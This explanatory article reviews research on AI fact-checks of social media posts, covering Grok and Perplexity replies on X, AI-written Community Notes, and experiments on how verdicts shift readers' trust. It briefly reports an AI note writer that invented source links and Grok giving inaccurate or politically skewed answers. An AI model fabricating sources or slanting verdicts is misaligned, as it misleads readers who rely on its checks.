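# How people respond to AI fact-checks of social media posts

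## What is an AI fact-check, and how is its effect on people measured?

An AI fact-check is a large language model's judgment of whether a post or headline is true, usually with a short explanation and sometimes with links. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. AI fact-checks became common on X (formerly Twitter) in 2025, when users could tag Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, or the search company Perplexity's assistant and get a public answer. Over the same period, large platforms were cutting back their work with professional fact-checkers, journalists who investigate claims and publish verdicts with evidence. Researchers have since studied whether people accept corrections from AI as readily as from journalists, and how people's beliefs change when the AI is wrong.

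### Four forms

The form of AI fact-check that most people have seen is a public reply. A user who doubts a post writes something like "@grok is this true?" beneath it, and Grok answers in the same thread. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026 and found a median wait of 59 seconds. Anyone reading the thread can see the answer, including people who didn't ask for it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, say this is how it differs from a private chat, because the reply becomes part of the conversation it is about.

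An AI can also draft a Community Note. Community Notes is X's system in which users write short notes on posts, and a note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. On 1 July 2025 X invited developers to build AI programs that propose notes. X promised, in an announcement quoted by PC Gamer, to mark these notes clearly and hold them to the same standard as human ones. People still rate the notes, but by May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible ones, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

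A label is text on the post itself, anything from the word "false" to a paragraph of explanation. Readers have not asked for it and cannot ask follow-up questions. Labels suit experiments because researchers can change the source label (the statement of who made the correction, such as an AI or a journalist) and keep everything else the same.

In a private chat, the reader asks the question and can ask for more detail. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a chatbot of this kind for two experiments with 705 Americans. It opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, kept its answer under 300 words, cited its sources and ended with a follow-up question. Participants had to exchange at least one message with it before rating a headline.

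We can't assume that findings about one form of AI fact-check apply to another. Someone who opens a chat has chosen to check a post and has read the answer, while most readers of a public reply came across it by accident.

### How an assistant produces a check

An assistant with web search follows roughly the same steps in all four forms. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides a good example, describing how a note writer that they ran on X for three months worked.

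The program first collects the post's text, time of posting, any images or video thumbnails, and the text of whatever it quotes or replies to. This context is needed because a post that says only "this is insane" above a quoted video contains no claim to check on its own. Next, a model turns the claim into search queries and retrieves pages. Li and Bakker used a version of Grok that can search posts on X as well as the web, and told it to look for sources from across the political spectrum. A different model, GPT-5-mini, then weighed the evidence and decided whether the post needed a note. It dropped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and the program checked each note for working links, length and opinionated phrasing before sending it to X.

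Errors can enter an AI fact-check between the search and the verdict. In the chatbot that He and colleagues built, each query returned up to 25 results, each with a date, a link, and a summary of the article written by a language model, so the chatbot could be judging a summary rather than the article itself. The choice of outlets also matters. He and colleagues made one version of their chatbot lean left and another lean right, partly by instructing the model to take a political stance and partly by letting it search only outlets with that leaning.

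*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes two more problems that Mahadevan, a journalist, found while running a note writer he built to cover American politics. Sometimes the search finds a fact-check on a related subject that does not settle the claim in the post, and the program then writes nothing. An earlier version also made up sources, so the program now discards any note in which the model has typed a web address itself, and attaches only addresses that came back from a real search.

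Grok's public replies show readers much less of this process. In Wack and Warren's collection, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any support. Grok refused or avoided the question on only 2.1% of the posts for which Wack and Warren had its answer, whereas Li and Bakker's program skipped more than a third of the posts it retrieved. The two sets of posts differ, so the gap is only indicative, but it reflects a difference in design, since a note writer may skip a post while an assistant is expected to reply when someone tags it.

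### How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. A majority of helpful ratings is not enough to publish it. The explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out the underlying model, which treats each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = overall average + leniency of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note)

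The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without information about raters' politics. Even so, the viewpoint number it estimates for each rater correlates closely with political ideology, negative for the left and positive for the right. The third term is the note's score, and a note goes public when that score passes a threshold.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours agreement across camps. Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. Every left-leaning rater gives the first note a 1 and every right-leaning rater gives it a 0, for an average of 0.8. The model fits these ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning raters.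 The second note averages 0.7 in both camps, so the model gives it a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.4. That is twice the first note's helpfulness, even though the second note's average rating is lower.

The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero with a fixed strength, and it takes many ratings to overcome that pull. Li and Bakker point out that this penalises late notes, because fewer people see them. This matters particularly for AI note writers, because X offers them a post only after enough users have flagged it.

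Contributors can also classify a post as "not misleading" and explain why it is accurate, but X never displays these notes, regardless of their ratings. Community Notes therefore cannot tell readers that a post they doubt is accurate. Wack and Warren traced the exclusion to a filter in X's published code and found 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample.

Fortune (2025) reported on a study that found more than 90% of notes are never published, and that those published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear. That average probably overstates the usual delay. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that ended up with a visible note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. Both delays are much longer than 59 seconds. Published notes can also lose their status. Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that earned helpful status in about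 three hours and lost it within a day or so, after the post's author urged more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down.

### The platforms' retreat from professional fact-checkers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, started paying outside organisations to check posts in 2016. When one of them rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified those who had shared it, according to PolitiFact, one of its American partners. Twitter moved away from fact-checkers before Meta did. After Musk bought it in 2022, he laid off many of its fact-checking staff and turned to Community Notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

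In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes modelled on X's. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. According to its *Community Notes* page, a full launch there would mean moving away from the fact-checkers. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in the region with a stake in the outcome, asked Meta to run notes and fact-checking side by side. Geo News reported that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, made a similar request.

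Fact-check labels appear on far more Meta posts than community notes do. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta published in its first year and a half in the United States with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the European Union in 2025. Much of the gap comes from copying. Meta's software applies one fact-checker's verdict to every duplicate of a post, while a note spreads to identical posts only if enough contributors agree that it should. The figures therefore show how many more posts carried a warning, not how many more claims fact-checkers examined. Meta also reduces a post's reach when a fact-checker rates it false, but not when it receives a note.

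### What experiments record

Belief, meaning how accurate the participant thinks the post is, is the most direct outcome. Trust is closely related. He and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in the information in a headline before and after the chat, on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". The trust change is the second rating minus the first. Researchers measure intention to share by asking people whether they would share a post, but people do not always do what they say they would. Engagement means likes, reposts, replies and views, which researchers count on the platform itself. These counts record real behaviour but do not directly measure belief. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests but could not see whether anyone accepted Grok's answer. Studies of Community Notes also use helpfulness ratings, which measure what people think of the correction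 but not whether it changed their minds about the post.

Participants in experiments may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This risk seems greatest when the same person rates the same headline just before and just after a correction. A separate group that sees no correction gives a cleaner comparison.

None of these measures shows by itself whether people have become better judges. For that, researchers use discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Take some invented average ratings on a five-point scale:

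| | True posts | False posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| After correction A | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| After correction B | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Both corrections lower belief in false posts by half a point, so a researcher who tested only false posts would judge them equally effective. But correction A makes people more suspicious of all posts without helping them tell true from false, while correction B makes them better at telling the two apart. Discernment can also rise because people believe true posts more. For example, a correction that left belief in false posts at 2.6 and raised belief in true ones to 3.9 would also score 1.3.

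Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, by Pfänder and Altay, which found people worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate ones seem less credible.

One side effect of fact-checking is the tainted truth effect, a fall in belief in a true item after someone wrongly flags it as false. If belief in a true post fell from 3.4 to 2.7 after an AI assistant mistakenly called it false, the effect would be 0.7 points. The effect depends on how often the checker errs and how readily people follow it, so each mistake does more harm when the checker is more persuasive.

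The implied truth effect occurs when people believe unflagged false items more because other items carry flags. Readers take the missing flag as a sign that the item is accurate. Suppose three of ten false posts, each rated 2.6 for belief, get a label. If the labelled posts fall to 2.1 and the other seven rise to 2.9, the average across all ten rises slightly, to 2.66. Labelling only some false posts can therefore do harm even when every label is correct. Community Notes covers few posts, even among those that people want checked. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, all of which someone had asked Grok about, 3.3% displayed a note. An assistant that answers on request may avoid some of this effect, because a reader who can ask about any post has less reason to read meaning into a missing label.

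### The benchmark: professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checks reduce belief in false headlines and sharing of them, but they don't eliminate either. In a study of over 14,000 Americans led by Cameron Martel, half the participants saw false headlines with warning labels and half saw the same headlines without them. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the labels cut belief in the headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. These are relative reductions, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a headline without the label, about 22 would still believe it with one. Among participants with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still cut sharing by more than 16%.

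In a literature review, He and colleagues found that corrections generally make the beliefs of both Democrats and Republicans more accurate, and that "backfire", where a correction strengthens the false belief, is uncommon. Two studies did find that labels from Facebook and from Twitter before Musk bought it had less effect on Republicans than on Democrats. The gains are sometimes modest, and some evidence suggests that they do not last.

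Most of this evidence concerns false claims, because professional fact-checkers seldom confirm true ones. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of some 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". An AI assistant will call any post true or false on request, but the human benchmark is solid only for its "false" verdicts and limited for its "true" ones.

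## Who asks an AI to check posts, and how good are the answers?

### How many requests, and about what

Between February and September 2025, people on X sent Grok and Perplexity more than 1.5 million English-language requests to check posts, according to *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the largest study of this habit so far. The researchers have revised the paper several times. They counted 1,671,841 requests in the February 2026 version and 1,555,275 in the September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite under its new title, *Fact-Checking Using AI*.

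In the February version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with these assistants, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. The fact-checking requests mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

*Asking Grok* puts the share higher, at 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. A language model sorted these exchanges by purpose, and two research assistants labelled 500 of them by hand. The model matched their labels reasonably well, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77 (guessing scores 0.5). The gap between 7.6% and 17.8% probably comes mostly from definitions, since the model also counted requests for evidence or sources as verification. The sample also covered all languages, with English accounting for 48.9% of prompts. General questions were the largest category (36.6%), followed by verification, debate (12.5%) and humour (9.9%).

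Demand for AI fact-checks does not seem to have faded. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of posts that tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true". The full number was therefore about 480,000, or 240,000 a month. The earlier count by Renault and colleagues, which also included requests to Perplexity, averaged about 195,000 a month. The comparison is rough because the two teams searched for different phrases and Grok only joined X in March 2025.

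In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of the answered requests concerned a stated fact or event. About 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% asked whether a quotation was real. War and geopolitics accounted for about 15% of the posts, as did domestic politics, but Wack and Warren's keyword method could not assign a topic to 41% of posts.

### Many requests are not sincere questions

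Tagging Grok can be a way of mocking someone. A user who replies "@grok is this true?" to an obvious joke, or to a politician they despise, may already be sure of the answer. Wack and Warren had a language model compare each request with the post it replied to, and the model classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

That number is uncertain because most requests consist of little more than "is this true?", so the model had to infer the user's attitude from the post. It is also much higher than the roughly 5% of answers that Renault and colleagues set aside as humorous, but their figure counts answers rather than requests, and Grok can answer a sarcastic request seriously.

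Rhetorical requests hardly affect the share of posts that Grok judges true, which rose from 51.4% to 53.2% when Wack and Warren excluded them. They matter more for who might be persuaded, because someone who tags Grok to win an argument wants support and may treat an unwelcome answer differently from someone who was unsure.

### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

Renault and colleagues report that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse is true of Perplexity. The researchers see this as a sign that attitudes towards particular AI models are becoming polarised. Both groups are more likely to ask about posts by Republicans than by Democrats.

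The split matters because the two assistants often give different answers. On posts that both had checked, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity could get opposite verdicts on the same post.

Most users seem to ask Grok only occasionally. In *Asking Grok*, 76.8% of users appeared once and 1.46% appeared five times or more. The first figure probably overstates how many people ask only once, because the paper used a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who tagged Grok ten times could easily appear in it once. The sample also covers Grok's first three months on X, when many people were trying it out. Users who appeared more than once used Grok to argue more often than those who appeared once (18.6% of their prompts against 10.3%) and to verify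 claims less often (15% against 20.2%).

### Few people see the answers

Grok's replies are public, but very few people see most of them. The median reply in *Asking Grok* received 44 impressions (the number of times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of the prompts were replies inside an existing thread, where casual readers seldom look. The median prompt came about five hours after the thread began. By contrast, the posts people asked about that had no Community Note averaged about 957,000 impressions, although a few posts with very large audiences raise that average.

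The researchers conclude that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public correction. This fits the typical reply, but the median doesn't reflect the exceptions. An answer near the top of a viral thread can reach far more people, and a popular post may attract hundreds of separate requests.

Community Notes have the opposite strengths to Grok, since everyone who sees a post can read its note but few posts get one. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3% of posts displayed a note, or about one post for every thirty Grok answers. Of the posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% had one before someone asked Grok. Grok's median delay in answering was 59 seconds in early 2026, down from 2.68 minutes in the *Asking Grok* sample a year earlier.

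Some users may be replacing Community Notes with Grok. Indicator reported on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data from before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after the launch. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in proposed notes and suspect substitution, but do not claim to have shown that Grok caused it. In *Asking Grok*, the number of times people tagged Grok under a post did not predict whether the post received a note request or a visible note. This comparison between posts does not rule out a decline across the platform.

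### About half the posts come back "true"

In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. When its less clear answers are included, it judged 40.0% of posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. If each request is counted separately, the share of clear verdicts that were "true" falls to 46.9%, because users made more requests per post about posts it judged false.

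The share of posts judged true was stable across subjects and numbers of likes. It ranged from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. It was 54.9% among the fifth of posts with the fewest likes and 49.1% among the fifth with the most. The public seems to expect a similar share. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" to such requests, the median answer was between 45% and 54%.

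If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, the posts people doubt are about as likely to be accurate as false, so an assistant that only debunked would be of no use for about half of them. But an assistant that guessed at random between true and false would also rate about half of the posts accurate, so this argument depends on how accurate Grok is.

### Why do posts by Republicans fail more often?

Renault and colleagues found that both assistants rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts. This difference has two main explanations, and both may be partly right.

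The models' training data, their instructions or the outlets they search could be biased to the left, which would make the models stricter with right-wing claims. US Vice President JD Vance has charged more broadly that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, disputes this, saying that Musk is the only owner who has been caught doing so.

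Alternatively, Republican-leaning accounts may post more false claims. Renault and colleagues point out that studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary people as judges have found the same pattern. Community Notes is the most useful comparison because left-leaning raters could not produce the pattern there alone. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, summarised by Indicator, found that Community Notes flags Republicans more often than Democrats. That finding is not conclusive, because contributors choose which posts to write about and may look harder at one side.

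A left-leaning model is also a less plausible explanation for Grok than for most assistants. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who asked chatbots to recommend candidates in nearly 500 elections. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of them. The study tested a newer Grok than the one that checked posts in 2025, and choosing a candidate is a different task from checking a claim, so the result is only suggestive. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its preferences came largely from the pages it found.

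AI fact-checks could pick up bias from their sources in the same way. An assistant that reads professional fact-checks will tend to repeat their verdicts, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), on the war in Iran, reports that Grok cited such fact-checks in some of its answers. When this happens, agreement between assistants and professionals is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because their verdicts are not independent.

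The ratings cover only posts that someone asked about, which can skew comparisons between the parties. If users ask about the wildest Republican posts but ordinary Democratic ones, a larger share of the checked Republican posts will fail, even if the two parties' posts are equally accurate overall.

Given the evidence from Community Notes, a real difference in content is the more likely explanation for much of the gap, but that evidence does not show that the models are neutral. A direct test would give a model identical claims and change only the author's apparent politics.

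### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered. They sorted the ratings into true, false and uncertain, then measured how often the assistants agreed with the fact-checkers and how often the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version of the paper, Grok agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The February version showed a clear gap between the two rates.

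| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

In February, Perplexity's agreement with the fact-checkers was 57.7%. Renault and colleagues described both assistants as significantly below the human level.

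More than half of the change in the gap arose because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often on the larger set of posts. This could be due to chance. If we treat each post as a single comparison, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for 100 posts and seven for 188. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it is too small to show whether Grok is level with the fact-checkers or several points behind.

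The two figures may also describe different versions of Grok. The newer figure is for Grok-3, while the 54.5% is for the public bot's replies on X. In February, Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets developers send questions directly to a model. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their scores were not significantly different from the human level. If the newer figure comes from the API, part of the improvement reflects a change in what the researchers tested.

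### Why expert disagreement limits the score

When Grok and a fact-checker disagree, the fact-checker may be wrong, or the post may have no clear answer. At least one of these happens often, because fact-checkers agree with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok's 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong 42% of the time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every post has one correct verdict, and each fact-checker independently finds it with probability p. When fact-checkers are wrong, they pick either of the two wrong verdicts with equal probability. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

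agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / 2

This equals 59.3% when p is about 0.75. An assistant that was always right would therefore agree with a fact-checker on only 75% of posts, because the fact-checker would be wrong on the rest. Under the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% agreement means it was right on about 73% of posts, close to the fact-checkers' 75%. The February figures would give 65% for Grok and 79% for the fact-checkers.

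Suppose that the disagreement comes from the posts, with fact-checkers always agreeing on clear ones and choosing among the three verdicts at random on unclear ones. The 59.3% agreement rate would then mean that only about 39% of the posts were clear. A perfect assistant would also score about 59.3%, since nobody can reliably match a random choice. Grok's 57.9% would mean that it was right on about 96% of the clear posts.

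The same two published numbers could therefore describe an assistant that gets about a quarter of all posts wrong or one that rarely errs when there is an answer to find. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Both calculations also assume that Grok and the fact-checkers make their mistakes independently. If they rely on the same faulty article, they will agree and both be wrong, and the score will overstate Grok's accuracy.

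Some of the disagreement probably comes from allowing a middle verdict. Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's answers and record the verdict in each as true, false, mixed or declined. This is easier than checking the posts, yet they agreed on only 84% of the answers. They agreed on 99% of the 72 answers that both coded as either true or false. If fact-checkers do the same, many of their disagreements are between "uncertain" and a firm verdict, which is a much smaller dispute than one between "true" and "false".

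Researchers can get a better standard by taking the majority verdict of several experts, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. In the first model above, a single fact-checker is right 75% of the time, while at least two out of three are right 84% of the time. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) shows the effect in a related field. Five people rated 30 AI answers for historical revisionism, and their agreement with one another was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A panel of AI judges reached 0.72 against the human majority. The two numbers measure different things, because a majority's ratings are steadier than any one person's, so the higher figure does not mean that the AI judges were better than the people.

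### What other yardsticks show

Comparing Grok with a second AI gives much higher figures. Wack and Warren took 600 requests, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, and had a Perplexity model check the posts without seeing Grok's answers. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity confirmed 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones.

These figures differ from the 52.6% agreement between Grok and Perplexity that Renault and colleagues found, mostly because the two teams counted differently. Wack and Warren's rates leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity could not resolve. If we put those back, treat "mixed" and "unresolved" as the same answer, and weight the verdicts by how often Grok gives them, agreement falls to about 61%. One model then calls a post true and the other calls it false on about 13% of posts, close to the 13.6% in the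 earlier study. Two models can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy.

The assistants' answers can be compared with visible Community Notes, which people write. According to Glauser, an early version of the paper by Renault and colleagues found that the assistants rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had called misleading. Similarly, in Wack and Warren's data, roughly 800 posts had both a clear verdict from Grok and a visible note, and Grok had called 152 of them (19%) true.

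Some of those conflicts are only apparent. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the notes on the 152 posts, and 57% disputed the post's main claim. Another 37% objected to the framing, supplied missing context, corrected a minor detail or pointed out that the claim was out of date. A note can be right that a post misleads while Grok is right that its main claim is true. Grok and the notes therefore contradict each other on the facts for around one in nine of these posts. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the hardest cases seldom get a visible note.

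Larger tests use the archives of fact-checking organisations. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models struggled to reproduce the ratings, even with web search and extra reasoning, and improved most when given a curated set of evidence. Chance plays little part in a result based on so many claims, but the models had to match the verdicts of one organisation, which uses fine distinctions such as "half true" and "mostly false". Without a second organisation's ratings of the same claims, we cannot tell how much of the mismatch is error and how much is the ordinary disagreement that Renault and colleagues measured.

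### Breaking news is harder

Most of the claims in the PolitiFact test were old by the time the models saw them, so the models may do worse on breaking news, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* points out. Cameron Martel, who led the warning-label study described earlier, told Glauser that language models have no existing body of information about unfolding events. Web search helps only after someone has published reliable reporting. Fact-checkers who rate a post later can also use evidence that did not exist when the assistant answered, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable at the time.

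DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 conflict and found that Grok gave answers that were inaccurate or contradicted one another. ASL19 found that Grok's record was still mixed in the 2026 war. These studies looked for failures in a difficult setting, as do tests that give chatbots known falsehoods, so their results should not be taken as a measure of everyday accuracy. But war is one of the subjects people ask about most.

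Indicator considers Grok right more often than wrong across many posts, but advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict. In March 2026, Indicator launched a public tracker of the posts that attract the most fact-check requests. A large number of "is this true?" replies is a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

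## Do people change their minds after an AI fact-check, and do their politics matter?

Recent experiments show that most people, whether on the left or the right, shift their views towards the verdict an AI gives them. It is less clear how much people resist an AI they associate with the other party.

### Grok's name splits readers by party

Alongside their count of requests on X, Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 American participants. They preregistered it, fixing their plan before they collected the data. They showed participants fact-checks written by language models and measured how accurate the participants' beliefs were. They also tested whether knowing which model had written the fact-check made a difference.

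The AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. The comparison is only a rough one, because the experiments used different claims and participants. Also, the warning-label study that Glauser describes labeled only false items, while an AI assistant also confirms true posts, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from those.

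When participants knew which AI had written a check, their responses to Grok's checks split along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity's did not. Rand, one of the three researchers, says trust in Grok also differs sharply by party. Republicans probably followed checks labeled as Grok's more than Democrats did, since Republicans on X were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok for fact-checks. Democrats were only 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity, which fits the lack of a partisan split in responses to its checks.

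A split like this could mean that Democrats trust a fact-check less when they know it comes from Grok, that Republicans trust it more, or both. If Democrats trust it less, naming Grok makes its correct answers less likely to persuade them. If Republicans trust it more, they benefit more from its correct answers but are also misled more by its mistakes.

Grok replies from its own account on X, so users can see which model wrote the fact-check. The condition in which participants knew the model is therefore the realistic one. Democrats who see a Grok fact-check on X will often be reading one that a Republican requested.

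### Chatbots built to lean left or right

He and colleagues tested the role of politics more directly by building a political slant into the chatbots. They ran two studies on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the assigned-bot study, 412 Americans each used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. In the free-choice study, 293 Americans each picked one of the two and used it throughout.

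Everyone began by rating their trust in eight political headlines. Half were true and half false, and the set was balanced between headlines favouring Democrats and headlines favouring Republicans. In the assigned-bot study, participants then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, in random order. After each conversation, they rated that headline again.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web live. The researchers listed example outlets for each one, such as The Guardian, HuffPost and Mother Jones for the left bot and Breitbart, Fox News and Newsmax for the right bot, but did not tell participants that either had a political slant. A blue or red badge on each citation showed its source's leaning. When participants placed the chatbots on a political scale at the end, most got the direction right.

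All the headlines came from the previous six months. The false ones came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. 38% of the true ones also came from fact-checking sites, and the rest came from Reuters and the Associated Press. To find out which party each headline favoured, the researchers asked a separate group of 356 people how good it would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. They dropped the headlines that favoured neither party and drew 33 from each of four groups: true and pro-Democrat, true and pro-Republican, false and pro-Democrat, and false and pro-Republican.

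### How far trust moved

The table gives the average trust change on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Assigned-bot study | Free-choice study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
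| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A correct verdict moved trust by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the scale's four-point range. Trust rose in some cases and fell in others, whereas most of the evidence on professional fact-checks concerns false claims.

A verdict of "false" lowered trust by 0.78 to 1.02 points whether or not it was correct. A verdict of "true" raised trust by about a point when the headline was true, but by less than half a point when it was false. Incorrect verdicts therefore reduced trust in true headlines more than they increased trust in false ones. This may be partly because participants began with more trust in the true headlines, so their ratings had more room to fall.

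The figures for wrong and "unverifiable" verdicts are less certain than the others because the chatbots gave far fewer of them. The left bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The effect of an "unverifiable" verdict on true headlines changed direction between the studies, so it is best treated as unknown.

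Did the chatbots make people better judges overall, once we count their mistakes? A rough calculation suggests that they did. Take the lowest accuracy in those ranges (80% on true headlines and 85% on false ones) and assume that every miss was a firm wrong verdict, which is the worst case. With the trust changes from the assigned-bot study, the average change is:

true headlines: 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 = +0.55

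false headlines: −0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.45 = −0.60

The gap between trust in true and false headlines would still widen by about 1.15 points, compared with 1.71 if the chatbots had never been wrong.

He and colleagues also report effect sizes as Cliff's delta. Delta is the chance that a random rating from one set is higher than a random rating from another, minus the chance that it is lower. It is 0 when neither set tends to be higher and 1 when every rating in the first set is higher than every rating in the second. Comparing ratings before and after a correct verdict gives values between 0.37 and 0.54, ignoring the sign. These are medium to large effects, and the effect of politics can be compared with them.

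### Measuring political distance

Political distance is how far a person's politics lie from those of a chatbot or a headline. He and colleagues placed people and chatbots on seven-point scales and calculated two distances:

distance from the chatbot = | reader's politics − where the reader places the chatbot |

distance from the headline = | reader's politics − headline's politics |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The earlier group rated the headline's politics on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a seven-point scale.

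On a seven-point scale where 1 means very conservative and 7 means very liberal, a reader at 6 who places the chatbot at 3 is 3 points away from it. If the earlier group rated a headline 1.5 out of 5, meaning that it strongly favours Republicans, that rating converts to 1.75 on the seven-point scale, so the reader is 4.25 points away from the headline.

The chatbot distance is based on where readers placed the chatbot politically, not on how the researchers built it. This makes sense, because a slant is unlikely to put off readers who don't notice it. But participants placed the chatbots after using them, so someone who disliked a verdict could have judged the chatbot biased because of it. In that case, the distance would be a result of the reader's resistance instead of its cause.

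The researchers also compared chatbots by their built-in slant, which readers' opinions cannot affect. Trust in true headlines rose only slightly more when the chatbot had the same slant as the reader (delta = 0.11). The difference was 0.09 when they compared chatbots by perceived slant. Both are far smaller than the effect of the verdict itself, which was 0.37 to 0.54.

### The one case where distance mattered

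The political distance between reader and chatbot made a clear difference only when a headline was true and far from the reader's politics. In that case, a politically distant chatbot raised trust in the headline less than a closer one did. For example, a conservative's trust in a true story that helps Democrats would rise less if the chatbot confirming it seemed liberal.

The researchers fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how several factors together predict the trust change. For true headlines in the assigned-bot study, the terms that involve distance from the chatbot were:

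0.099 × chatbot distance − 0.051 × chatbot distance × headline distance

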